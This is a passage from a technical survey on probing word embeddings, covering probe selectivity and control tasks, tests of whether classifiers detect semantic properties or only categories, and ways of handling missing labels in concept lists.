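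Their experiments show how far real probes are from the ideal. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's, because one can work out the word from its BERT vector. The researchers trained 50 networks for each estimate and kept the best, but BERT still did no better than fastText in six of eleven languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. The researchers blame the limited training data and call for a precise definition of how easily a probe can extract information.

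They also object that control tasks reward probes for being bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which suggests low selectivity, but the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. The random tags depend only on the word, so a high score on them may mean that the vectors make words easy to identify, not that the probe is too powerful.

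### Measuring how easy the information is to extract

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure. An encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the original, but it is useless to a reader without the key. They instead measure usable information, which depends on a chosen family of classifiers, such as all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve. On this view, choosing a family means proposing a hypothesis about how the vectors encode the classes, so logistic regression and the hidden-layer network test different hypotheses about WIKI-PSE. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately don't say which family is correct.

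Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort of learning. In their setup, two people have the vectors, but only one has the labels and wants to send them in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. Both people train the same probe on these labels and use it to compress the next batch, then repeat the process, retraining each time on everything sent so far. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 0.5 takes a full bit. If the vectors make a pattern easy to find, the probe learns it early and the total number of bits stays small.

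For ELMo's first contextual layer, their probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The accuracies look similar, but the real tags took 96 kilobits and the random ones 515. The contrast is even clearer in the lowest layer, which is static. The probe scored higher there on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), because real tags partly depend on context. Selectivity is therefore negative, but the real tags still took fewer kilobits than the random ones (173 against 302).

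A second version of the method adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. *Pareto Probing* (2020) points out that this number of bits depends on prior assumptions about which weights are likely, so a researcher could choose assumptions that favour a particular probe. It recommends showing accuracy across a range of probe complexities.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still have no agreed way to choose a probe's strength. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) write that the debate "was never solved by the probing literature", and they show that the same problem arises in experiments that test whether a network follows a certain algorithm by changing its internal vectors. These experiments transform the vectors, swap part of the result with the corresponding part from another input, and check whether the output changes as the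 algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that solves the task, some non-linear transformation makes the algorithm fit the network. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find this transformation, but in their experiments it did, even for language models with random weights. Experiments that intervene on a network therefore also need a limit on how powerful the transformation can be.

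Linear probes have drawn criticism too. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed two numbers through a random, untrained network. When the network had about 100 units or more, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly. In a trained image model, linear probes could locate objects well, but the objects' positions accounted for only 18% of the variation in the model's vectors. The result for random networks applies less to word vectors, because random word vectors would contain nothing that helps to classify a new word, whereas an image already contains the positions of its objects and random processing can preserve them.

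In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that asking whether a model represents concepts linearly makes sense only if the model, layer, concept and data are named. Their example is a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white were only 62–75% accurate, but probes for whether it belonged to the current player or the opponent reached 99%. Whose turn it is determines how ownership maps to colour, but a linear probe can't generally combine turn and ownership to get the colour. The WIKI-PSE results also depend on the data, since the hidden layer's advantage nearly vanished on a different selection of words.

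*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) accepts non-linear probes and proposes a requirement for deciding which kinds are justified: a family of probes should give the same results after any invertible linear map and shift of the vectors. This suits word2vec, whose equally good solutions can differ by such a map. Logistic regression and the hidden-layer network meet the requirement if training doesn't penalise large weights, but a nearest-neighbour method with cosine similarity fails it.

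Many researchers start with a linear probe and check whether a stronger one changes the conclusion. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that probes with hidden layers raised accuracy across its models but led to the same findings. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) also applies the stronger probe to its baseline, a list of the words in the text. At one early layer of an image-and-text model, adding hidden layers to the probe raised the score for spatial relations from 0.045 to 0.214, still well below the 0.359 that a linear probe achieved from the word list.

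Control tasks are also still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the standard check on a probe's accuracy. Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. Early states help more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves that shortcut but removes any other pattern. All 50 probes beat their controls, so they had learned more than position.

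## Has the classifier found a property or only a category?

Testing a classifier on new words rules out success by memorising labels, but the classifier can still succeed by learning a category that overlaps with the property. Suppose the property is "flies". The test words name 50 things that fly (45 birds and 5 aircraft) and 50 that don't (48 pieces of furniture and 2 flightless birds). A classifier that only detects birds finds 45 of the 50 flying things and wrongly labels the 2 flightless birds as flying. Its F1 is 0.93, although it uses no information about flight.

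A harder test set might have 50 things that fly (20 birds, 15 insects and 15 aircraft) and 50 that don't (15 flightless birds, 20 land vehicles and 15 mammals). The bird detector's F1 falls to 0.47 on this set. But a network with a hidden layer could learn to detect birds, insects and aircraft separately and answer yes to all of them. It would score 0.87, and its only mistakes would be the flightless birds. The test therefore needs both varied positives and hard negatives, words like "penguin" that resemble the positives but lack the property.

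### Finding words that lack a property

Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, tested word2vec's Google News vectors for properties such as being dangerous or having wheels. They started from the property norms of the Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB), which cover 638 concepts. For each concept, thirty people listed what it is, has, does or is made of. The published norms include every property that at least two people listed.

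A concept may have a property that the norms don't list, because people leave out things that are obvious or don't come to mind. For example, the norms list a falcon as a bird but not as an animal. Someone has to check that a concept lacks a property before its word can serve as a reliable negative.

Sommerauer and Fokkens first used logical relations between properties to label words. For example, a bird must be an animal, and a food almost certainly has no wheels. They checked the resulting lists by hand, so the labels were reliable, but nearly all the negatives for "has wheels" were foods, animals and plants. A classifier could separate these from the positives by recognising vehicles.

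They then looked for harder cases by averaging the vectors of a property's known positives and collecting words close to that average, along with neighbours of a few hand-picked words ("car", "sledge" and "ship" for wheels). Crowd workers judged whether the property applied to each word, answering yes, mostly, possibly or no. In the experiments, they counted "yes" and "mostly" as positives and "no" as negatives, and left out "possibly".

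### Classifiers against overall similarity

For each property, Sommerauer and Fokkens trained a logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. They trained on all the words but one, tested on the remaining word, and repeated this for every word.

Sommerauer and Fokkens compared both classifiers with a nearest-neighbour method, which averages the vectors of the positive examples and labels as positive the words closest to that average. This method uses only overall similarity, whereas a classifier can give some directions in the space more weight than others. If only the classifiers succeeded, they took this as a sign that the vectors hold the property. If every method failed, the vectors probably don't hold it.

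The table shows F1 for nine properties. The "always yes" column shows the F1 from assigning the property to every word, which depends only on the numbers of positives and negatives.

| Property | Positives, negatives | Always yes | Nearest neighbours | Logistic regression | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| used in cooking | 142, 61 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| found in seas | 83, 72 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
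| has wheels | 79, 349 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| dangerous | 177, 104 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| kills | 101, 69 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| made of wood | 87, 282 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| black | 42, 89 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| yellow | 24, 68 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| red | 29, 80 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Sommerauer and Fokkens read these results as a first indication that the vectors capture properties that matter for how things interact, such as being dangerous, but not perceptual ones, such as colour.

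The nearest-neighbour method is a weak baseline for some of these properties. For "used in cooking" it scores 0.29, below the 0.82 for always answering yes. It accepts at most the 1,000 closest entries in the whole vocabulary, so it misses many positives when a property covers both foods and utensils. Its low score doesn't show that overall similarity is useless for finding cooking words.

The F1 scores also aren't directly comparable between properties, because the share of positives differs. If the network's precision and recall for "dangerous" are both 0.88, it finds 88% of the positives and mislabels about 20% of the negatives as positive. With the same error rates on the 24 positives and 68 negatives for "yellow", its F1 would be 0.72. The gap between "dangerous" and "yellow" would shrink from 0.24 to 0.08.

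### Suspiciously high scores

Sommerauer and Fokkens had predicted that classifiers would fail on "black" and "made of wood", since texts rarely mention these properties. The scores were high, which they attributed to the choice of example words. Many of the negative examples for "made of wood" were animals and foods, and many of the positive examples for "black" were animals, so a classifier could do well on both by recognising animals and foods.

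The same objection applies to "used in cooking", which had the highest score and fitted the paper's prediction. Some of its negative examples also came from logical exclusion, and it had too few crowd-checked words to be tested on those alone.

They could run that test for three properties. On crowd-checked words only, the network's F1 fell from 0.88 to 0.86 for "dangerous", from 0.86 to 0.84 for "kills" and from 0.98 to 0.96 for "found in seas". This is the best evidence in the study that the classifiers do more than separate broad categories. The network also distinguished between members of the same category, labelling "rhinoceros" as dangerous but not "zebra" or "giraffe".

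Some of its other successes are less impressive. It correctly labelled "imitation pistol" and "imitation handgun" as not dangerous, but only one word was left out at a time, so each was in the training data when the other was tested. A classifier could get both right just because they are nearly the same.

An earlier run on the unchecked norms also suggests that the classifiers depend on similarity. The more alike a property's positive examples were, the better the network did, with a rank correlation of 0.59 (0.72 for the nearest-neighbour method). For example, the network's F1 was 0.92 for "makes music", which applies mostly to instruments, but 0.21 for "heavy", which applies to many kinds of things.

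### Words for both an animal and a food

"Chicken", "rabbit" and "turkey" each name both an animal and a food. Sommerauer and Fokkens expected a classifier to find both properties in such a word's vector, even if one meaning was more common. They trained classifiers for "animal" and "food" on words with only one of the two meanings, then tested them on a set that included words with both.

F1 was 0.88 for "animal" but only 0.36 for "food". When a word was used mainly for one of these meanings, the classifier gave it only that label. This fits Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' finding that classifiers tended to miss a word's rarer meanings with the Wikipedia classes.

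The training data may also cause the failure. If the negatives for "food" are animals that people don't eat, the classifier can learn that signs of being an animal count against being a food. It would then reject "rabbit" even if the vector contained plenty of information about stews. Adding words that can mean either an animal or a food to the training data would show whether the vectors or the training labels caused the failure.

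### A dataset with more hard cases

Sommerauer's doctoral thesis, *Diagnosing Semantic Properties in Distributional Representations of Word Meaning* (2022), returned to the question with a larger dataset and stricter controls. The dataset covers 21 properties and 1,756 concepts, averaging 86 positives and 57 negatives per property. Some candidates for "fly" came from categories such as birds, insects and vehicles, which all have members that can't fly. Others were words close to known positives in a vector space.

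Ten crowd workers judged each statement about a word and a property, and Sommerauer filtered out annotations from workers who contradicted themselves too often. Agreement was still only 0.40, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of the disagreement is reasonable, since people may differ on whether a leopard is yellow.

The new labels also define a positive more loosely than the 2018 labels did. A word now counts as positive even if only some of the things it names have the property, so "taxi" and "piano" are positives for "blue". Text about pianos is unlikely to reveal that a few of them are blue, so a poor result for "blue" is weak evidence about words for things that are typically blue.

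Sommerauer, who designed the experiments with Fokkens and Piek Vossen, ran them on three sets of skip-gram vectors, trained on Wikipedia, the Gigaword news archive and Google News. The classifiers were logistic regression and four neural networks with one or two hidden layers. Each property had 84 to 165 usable words, 60% of them for training.

### The control task

Hewitt and Liang's random labels don't work as a control here because every test word is new to the classifier. Sommerauer therefore designed a control that measures how well a classifier can do using only overall similarity.

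Each control task starts from a random word in a property's dataset, adds that word's nearest neighbour, then the new word's nearest neighbour, and so on. A chain might run from "penguin" to "albatross" to "seagull". Once the chain has as many words as the property has positives, its words become the control task's positives and the remaining words become the negatives. The chain mixes words with and without the property, so the property helps little in predicting the labels. Selectivity is the F1 on the real property minus the average F1 on ten such controls.

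Classifiers had an average F1 between 0.75 and 0.82 on the controls, compared with 0.57 for random vectors and 0.53 for always choosing the larger class. An F1 near 0.8 on a real property may therefore reflect only overall similarity.

Seven properties had positive selectivity with all three sets of vectors: fly, wings, wheels, lays eggs, juicy, square and used in cooking. For several properties the margin was tiny. Nine had negative selectivity every time: black, blue, green, red, hot, warm, cold, round and roll. For the other five, including "dangerous" and "yellow", the result depended on which vectors were used.

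Negative selectivity doesn't prove that a property is absent, because the control is the easier task. Its chain is built from similar words, while the real positives come from many categories and have hard negatives close by. "Hot" could therefore be harder to predict than membership of a chain even if the vectors contain some information about temperature.

### The ceiling task

A classifier could also fail because it has too few examples or because one class is much larger than the other. Sommerauer checked this with a ceiling task, which uses information that word vectors are known to encode strongly. The positives were words for women, such as "nun" and "actress", and the negatives were words for men or for people of either gender. For nearly every property, she built a version of this task with the same numbers of positives and negatives as the property's own dataset.

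All of these versions had clearly positive selectivity with the Wikipedia vectors. Small, unbalanced datasets therefore can't fully explain the failures on real properties. The classifier did badly on "roll", which had one of the smallest datasets, but it learned gender easily from a dataset of the same size and balance.

However, gender is an unusually easy case, because words such as "herself" occur near the positives and rarely near the negatives. The ceiling task shows that about a hundred words are enough to learn a strong signal, but a weaker one might need several hundred.

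### Errors on the hard cases

The most revealing test uses words whose nearest neighbour in the training data has the opposite label. For example, the training word closest to "duck" in the Wikipedia vectors was "rabbit", which doesn't fly. A classifier that relies on overall similarity will tend to get "duck" wrong, while one that detects flight should get it right.

Adding up Sommerauer's counts for all the properties gives these results:

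| Task and vectors | Right when the nearest training word has the same label | Right when it has the opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| 21 properties, Wikipedia | 641 of 716 (90%) | 132 of 267 (49%) |
| 21 properties, Gigaword | 647 of 725 (89%) | 108 of 270 (40%) |
| Gender, Wikipedia | 697 of 716 (97%) | 174 of 216 (81%) |

Copying the label of the nearest training word would get every word in the last column wrong. The classifiers get some of them right, so they are doing more than that. But they do no better than chance on the 21 properties, and much better than chance only on gender.

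With the Wikipedia vectors, the classifiers wrongly classified ducks and pheasants as unable to fly. They correctly classified quails as able to fly, although the nearest training word was "deer", puffins as able to fly, although the nearest was "penguin", and albatrosses as laying eggs, although the nearest was "whale". Sommerauer suspects that they learned narrow categories, such as particular kinds of bird, instead of the properties. A classifier that learns enough narrow categories will be right about most words without detecting the property. Telling the two apart requires testing words in the same category that need different answers, such as "puffin" and "penguin", and one correct answer for "puffin" is not enough evidence that the classifier detects the property.

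Some of the errors may come from the labels. "Machine" and "toy" count as positives for "fly", although most machines and toys don't fly. "Window" counts as made of wood, which is true of some frames but not of the glass. Sommerauer notes that confirming the explanation would take a larger and more systematic analysis. Each property also has few hard cases, between 3 and 29.

The same test would suit the network with 637 concepts. Most of its concepts are categories, such as "province" and "composer", so it should detect categories, but it could still confuse neighbouring ones. One could take test words labelled "province" whose nearest training word is a district and not a province, and count how many the network gets right. This would need verified labels, because a concept that the Microsoft graph doesn't list for a word may still apply to it.

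### How the later results change the earlier reading

The 2018 study suggested a divide between properties that affect how things interact and properties that people perceive. Seven properties appear in both studies:

| Property | Network F1 in 2018 | Positive selectivity in 2022 | Hard cases right, Wikipedia | Hard cases right, Gigaword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| used in cooking | 0.98 | all three sets of vectors | 14 of 16 | 9 of 10 |
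| has wheels | 0.96 | all three | 3 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| dangerous | 0.88 | Wikipedia only | 7 of 14 | 1 of 10 |
| made of wood | 0.85 | Wikipedia only | 3 of 7 | 3 of 11 |
| black | 0.77 | none | 4 of 13 | 4 of 15 |
| yellow | 0.64 | Wikipedia only | 7 of 12 | 7 of 17 |
| red | 0.54 | none | 16 of 29 | 10 of 28 |

"Dangerous" was the main example of a captured property in 2018, but it now scores no higher than the control with the same Google News vectors. On the hard cases in the Wikipedia vectors, it scores about the same as "red" and "yellow", so the difference between the two kinds of property largely disappears there. The high scores for "black" and "made of wood" also mostly fail to hold up, as Sommerauer and Fokkens had suspected.

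Two of the strongest results for real properties come from datasets that are among the least reliable. The classifier still does well on "used in cooking" in both tests, but Sommerauer had already flagged that dataset as risky. Its positives and negatives differ in word frequency, and the positives form a group that is easy to separate. The dataset for "lays eggs" has the same problems, and the classifier also does well on it, getting 6 of 7 hard cases right in both corpora.

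Sommerauer concludes that static embeddings are "unlikely to capture property-specific information". The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, that none of these experiments clearly shows a classifier finding a property separately from the categories that share it. The words and the definition of a positive also changed after 2018, and some properties had less training data (about 70 words for "dangerous" instead of 280), so the controls alone don't explain the change in results. Running the new control task on the 2018 words would separate these causes.

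### What the training text contains

Sommerauer also examined the text behind two of the sets of vectors, Wikipedia and Gigaword, to see what the classifiers could have used. She looked for words that occur within two words of a property's positives and help to distinguish them from negatives in the same category, then sorted these context words by hand. Of the 1,767 context words for "red" in Gigaword, only "red" itself expressed the property directly. Another 95 named red things, such as "blood", or were related words, and the rest had nothing to do with redness. Across both corpora, the properties that classifiers learned differed from the others mainly in having stronger indirect evidence of this kind. For example, none of the context words selected for "lays eggs" in Wikipedia expressed egg-laying directly, but the classifiers still beat the control, probably because egg-laying animals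 occur near the names of similar animals. These results support the explanation that the classifiers learned categories, although the comparison relies on somewhat arbitrary cutoffs and shows only a correlation. Sommerauer suggests testing this more directly by changing the text, retraining the vectors and seeing how the classifiers respond. For instance, one could delete "red" wherever it occurs near a red thing. If the classifier's score stayed the same, it wasn't relying on that word.

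## When the concept list leaves out true labels

A zero in a multi-hot label may mean that the concept doesn't apply to the word or that nobody recorded that it does, but training treats both cases the same way.

In *On the Transitivity of Hypernym-Hyponym Relations in Data-Driven Lexical Taxonomies*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues looked for true relations missing from Probase, the source of the Microsoft Concept Graph. They followed chains of relations. If Newton is a physicist and physicists are scientists, then Newton should be a scientist. Some chains fail. For example, Einstein is a scientist and "scientist" is a profession, but Einstein isn't a profession. They trained a classifier to separate good chains from bad ones, using evidence such as how many other physicists Probase lists as scientists. It accepted 3.86 million new relations, more than a tenth as many as the public graph contains,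 and 92.5% of a random sample of 200 were correct.

Adding these relations wouldn't fix the labels of the 637-concept network. An inferred pair has a count of zero, so its rep score is zero and it fails the cutoff, which already removes many true labels.

### Random gaps lower the outputs

Suppose a concept applies to a fraction q of the words in a group that the network can't tell apart, and a share m of the true labels is missing at random. Then only a fraction (1 − m)q of the words are labeled 1, and with unweighted binary cross-entropy the network learns to output (1 − m)q instead of q. If 80 out of 100 words are foods and the graph lists only 40 of them, the best output is 0.4 instead of 0.8, and a threshold of 0.5 rejects all 100 words.

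In their survey of this problem, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) point out that random gaps don't change the ranking of words for a concept, because every output shrinks by the same factor. Dividing the outputs by 1 − m restores the true probabilities. In the example, lowering the threshold to 0.25 instead assigns the same labels.

Finding m is difficult. Forty labels per 100 words fit q = 0.8 with half the labels missing, but they also fit q = 0.4 with none missing, so the labels alone don't determine m. One solution is to collect 100 words that are certainly foods and count how many the graph lists as foods.

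The 637-concept network may have been trained with rescaled categorical cross-entropy, in which only each concept's share of the total matters. If every concept is missing the same fraction of its true labels, those shares don't change. But if "meal" is missing a larger fraction than "dish", the network will rank "meal" too low for every food.

### Test scores suffer from the same gaps

The test labels come from the same incomplete list. Suppose the network labels 100 words as food, 90 of them correctly. If half the food labels are missing at random, only about 45 of those 90 words are listed as food, and the rest count as errors.

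| | True value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90/100 = 0.90 | 45/100 = 0.45 |
| Recall | 90/120 = 0.75 | 45/60 = 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Measured precision is (1 − m) times the true precision. Measured recall equals the true recall on average, because the 60 recorded foods are a random sample of all 120.

Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive corrections for several scores. One is for AUC, the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative:

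AUC = (measured AUC − α/2) / (1 − α)

Here α is the share of unlabeled words that truly belong to the concept. For a typical concept in the 637-concept data, α would be only about 0.002 even if half the labels were missing. A measured AUC of 0.900 would then correspond to a true value of about 0.901, while measured precision would be half the true figure. AUC is therefore much safer than precision for rare concepts with incomplete labels.

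The published precision figures also limit how many labels can be missing at random. The network labelled 25 test words as islands, and 24 of them are listed as islands in the graph. If half the island labels were missing at random, at most about 12 would be listed, so random gaps can't explain why the network found only 38% of the islands. For "artist", 19 of the 44 assignments counted as false, but some of those words may be artists that the graph doesn't list, which someone could check by hand.

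### Gaps with a pattern do more harm

Labels rarely go missing at random. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, note that the recorded positives may be those that are easier to obtain or more obvious. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, give an example. Most people list "has a long neck" for giraffes and swans but for few other things. When asked directly, most agree that ducks, beer bottles and cellos have long necks too.

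With invented numbers, the effect on a network might be:

| Group of words | Share with a long neck | Share of true labels recorded | Best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| giraffes, swans and similar animals | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| bottles and string instruments | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| other animals | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The network ranks other animals above cellos, and changing the threshold can't correct that. The test doesn't reveal the problem, because its labels have the same gaps. A network that detects only long-necked animals gets a high score, while one that correctly labels "cello" loses precision.

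Bekker and Davis show that a milder pattern, in which the chance of a label depends only on q and rises with it, does not change the ranking. The graph's cutoff may partly follow this pattern, since it favours typical members of a concept.

### Asking a person about the highest-scoring words

Checking every zero by hand would take too long, but the zeros most likely to be wrong belong to words that score high without a label. In 2020, researchers built a labelling procedure around such words, using fastText vectors for 250,000 words, each scaled to length 1:

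1. A person supplies a few keywords for a concept, such as "smoking", "smoker" and "tobacco".
2. The program adds random words as negatives and trains a logistic regression.
3. The classifier scores the rest of the vocabulary and sorts it.
4. The person goes through the top of the list, adds the words that belong as positives and the ones that don't as negatives, and trains again.

Random negatives are fairly safe in a vocabulary this large. If a concept has 500 members, only about 2 in 1,000 random words will belong to it. The person later adds hard negatives, which are more informative.

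For 30 concepts, the researchers collected 32,686 positive and 15,774 negative examples. The classifiers' micro-averaged F1 was 0.91 on a held-out tenth of these, but always answering yes would score about 0.81, because about two thirds of the examples are positive. The test also covers only words that someone labelled, so it doesn't show how many members of a concept the classifiers missed in the whole vocabulary.

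This matters most when the gaps in the list follow a pattern. Someone who starts from "giraffe" and "swan" will probably see a list of animals, and "cello" may never rank near the top. The procedure can find missing words that resemble the known ones, but a person has to think of the others.

The classifiers also work in other languages if the word vectors are aligned, as in Raithel and Schwarzenberg's cross-lingual experiment. They trained one on the three English smoking words and applied it to German and Dutch. The top eight words in each language were all relevant, including "Raucher" (smoker) and "sigaretten" (cigarettes). But this is a single concept, and five of the eight German words are forms of "rauchen" (to smoke), so a list of nearest neighbours might have done as well.

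The main cost is labour. The 30 concepts took about 1,600 labels each, and 637 concepts at that rate would take about a million.

### Rewarding likely concepts and penalising opposites

Wu, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *(Un)likelihood Training for Interpretable Embedding*, changed the loss instead of the labels. Their system searches for video clips that match a written query. It turns clips and queries into vectors in a shared space, and a single-layer decoder with sigmoid outputs translates each vector into concepts. The labels are the words in a clip's captions, which leave out most of what the clip shows. Captions for similar clips may also use different words, such as "woman" and "lady".

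The likelihood loss averages the errors on recorded and unrecorded concepts separately. With p_i as the output for concept i, it is

L = λ · mean(−ln p_i over recorded concepts) + (1 − λ) · mean(−ln(1 − p_i) over unrecorded concepts)

where λ is 0.2. Suppose captions mention 10 of the 14,717 concepts in the largest experiment. Each recorded concept then has a weight of 0.2/10 and each unrecorded one a weight of 0.8/14,707, which is about 370 times smaller. The network can therefore predict "lady" for a clip labelled "woman" at little cost.

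This acts like a large class weight and inflates the outputs in the same way. With these numbers, an output of 0.99 corresponds to a probability of about 0.21 that a caption mentions the concept. The loss raises the outputs of wrong concepts as well as missing ones, especially when the concepts often occur together. For example, "man" and "woman" appear together in many captions, so the network tends to predict both.

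The unlikelihood loss is meant to correct this. Wu and colleagues looked up each concept's opposites in WordNet, which gives "arise" and "stand" for "sit", for example. The loss is

U = (1/R) Σ_i Σ_t −ln(1 − p_t)

where R is the number of recorded concepts, i runs over those concepts, and t runs over the opposites of i that the captions don't mention. If the captions mention "outdoors" but not "indoors", a high output for "indoors" adds to the loss. If they mention both "man" and "woman", neither adds anything.

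The total loss is L + αU, with α = 0.01. Even with this small α, in the example with 10 recorded concepts, U adds about 18 times the penalty that L already gives "indoors" for being unrecorded. WordNet is an easy source of probable negatives, though nobody verifies them for each clip.

Wu and colleagues measured how often the decoder rejected the opposite of a concept when it should have, and how often it rejected a concept that the captions did mention:

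| Test data | Training | Opposites correctly rejected | Mentioned concepts wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video clips | L only | 70% | 19% |
| Video clips | L and U | 87% | 29% |
| Captions | L only | 73% | 2.1% |
| Captions | L and U | 94% | 3.6% |

The decoder had reported "woman" for 756 clips showing only men, and that number fell to 271. Each clip had about 40 captions, so the absence of a word is better evidence than it would be with a single caption.

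The effect on search was smaller. These are average precision scores, which are higher when relevant clips appear earlier in the results, over six years of queries from the TRECVid evaluation:

| Search method | L only | L and U, penalising all opposites | L and U, sparing mentioned opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching concepts | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.209 |
| Matching vectors | 0.231 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
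| Both | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.261 |

The gain disappears if the loss also penalises opposites that the captions mention. Wu and colleagues report an average gain of 587% in concept search for queries involving opposites, but percentage gains can be huge when the starting score is near zero. The overall average rose by 7%.

Another comparison tests whether a trained decoder reads vectors better than cosine similarity. With the clips' concepts held fixed, choosing the query's concepts by word2vec similarity gave an average score of 0.139, while the decoder gave 0.173 with L only and 0.209 with both losses. This is stronger evidence than the two "listening" lists because it measures task performance, but the decoder also had the advantage of training on video captions.

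The method sometimes removes correct concepts because it uses a dictionary's opposites regardless of context. It suppressed "dark" for a query about someone lighting a candle, although the darkness helps to identify the scene. It also suppressed "old" for "a 12-year-old young boy". With α = 1, the network gave low outputs to most concepts that have opposites, even some that appeared in the captions.

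It would also do little for the 637 concepts from the Microsoft graph. "Province", "composer" and "salad" have no obvious opposites, so a designer would need another source of contradictions, such as a rule that no island is a composer. Without one, only the likelihood loss would remain, and it inflates the outputs.

### Filling the gaps with language models

A more direct solution is to produce more labels automatically. *Improving Interpretable Embeddings for Ad-hoc Video Search* (2024) uses a dataset with several automatically generated captions per video. It also adds phrases to the concept list, since the separate words "sign" and "language" don't convey the meaning of "sign language".

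Suresh and colleagues used language models to add features that people had left out of feature norms. People had listed features for 786 concepts, and the researchers kept about 8,200 of these features, which gave 6.4 million concept-feature pairs. Each pair had a one if people had listed the feature for the concept and a zero if they had not. For each zero, the researchers used the open model Flan-T5 XXL to classify whether the feature was true of the concept, and the output was yes for 534,010 pairs. They ran those pairs through GPT-4o and changed the zero to a one only if its output was also yes. The average number of features per concept rose from about 20 to about 700.

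To choose the models, they had people judge 10,545 random pairs, with at least five judgments each, and compared the models with the 6,122 pairs on which everyone agreed. The two-model method distinguished true pairs from false ones well, with a d′ above 3.0. (A d′ of 3 would result, for example, from accepting 93% of true pairs and 7% of false ones.)

This doesn't guarantee that most of the new labels are right, because false pairs greatly outnumber true ones. If 6 million pairs are false, accepting 2% of them adds 120,000 wrong labels, more than a fifth of all the labels in the final table. The comparison also leaves out the roughly 40% of pairs that people disagreed on, where a model's answers are hardest to judge.

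The reported average of about 700 features per concept may describe the table before GPT-4o checked Flan-T5's yes answers. Flan-T5 said yes to 679 features per concept, and people listed another 20, which makes 699. If the average describes the table after the check, GPT-4o rejected almost nothing. But Suresh and colleagues found that Flan-T5 says yes too readily and that GPT-4o's check improved accuracy.

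They also tested the completed table on 1,424 questions, such as whether an accordion is more like a flute or a geyser, chosen because the original and completed tables gave opposite answers. The majority answer among 31 participants matched the completed table on 86.2% of the questions and fastText vectors on 60.4%. The new labels therefore capture real similarities that the human lists missed. But a model that gave every instrument the same features could also get the accordion question right, so the test provides little evidence about individual labels.

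Labels from a language model pose a particular problem for interpreting word embeddings, because the labels and the embeddings both come from text. If the model wrongly gives a feature to a whole category, a classifier can learn the same mistake from the word vectors and score well when tested against the model's labels. The test words therefore need labels from people, even if a model supplies the training labels.

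For the 637-concept network, a full check would cover about 51 million word-concept pairs, eight times as many as Suresh and colleagues checked. Checking only each word's ten highest-scoring unrecorded concepts would reduce this to about 800,000 pairs, but it would miss true labels that the network scores low.

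## Predicting human feature ratings, and words in context

One way to avoid missing labels is to ask people the same questions about every word. Binder, Conant and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation*, asked 65 questions about each of 535 English words, such as how much the thing has a characteristic taste or makes a loud sound. People answered from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much), so a feature can apply partly. Ratings are missing only for a few questions that make no sense for some parts of speech, such as whether a verb looks complex.

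The 65 features cover the senses, movement, space, time, cause, social life, thought and emotion. Binder and colleagues chose them because research suggests that the brain has a distinguishable system for each. The words are 434 nouns, 62 verbs and 39 adjectives. In each session, an online participant read a sentence that showed which meaning of a word to consider, then rated the word on every feature. The researchers dropped the 7% of sessions that agreed least with the average for the word, which left about 29 sessions per word. Readers can download the ratings from the Medical College of Wisconsin's *Brain-Based Semantic Representations* page.

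| Word | Vision | Bright | Cognition | Benefit | Harm | Pleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 5.35 | 1.10 | 0.35 | 3.58 | 2.81 | 3.94 |
| love | 0.79 | 0.48 | 4.52 | 4.93 | 1.76 | 5.48 |

A rating of 2.81 places dogs between harmful and harmless, whereas a yes-or-no list would have to put them in one group or the other. But some features are vaguer than their names suggest. "Color" measures whether a thing has a characteristic colour, not which one, and "Temperature" is the higher of its ratings for hot and for cold.

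### Output, loss and scores

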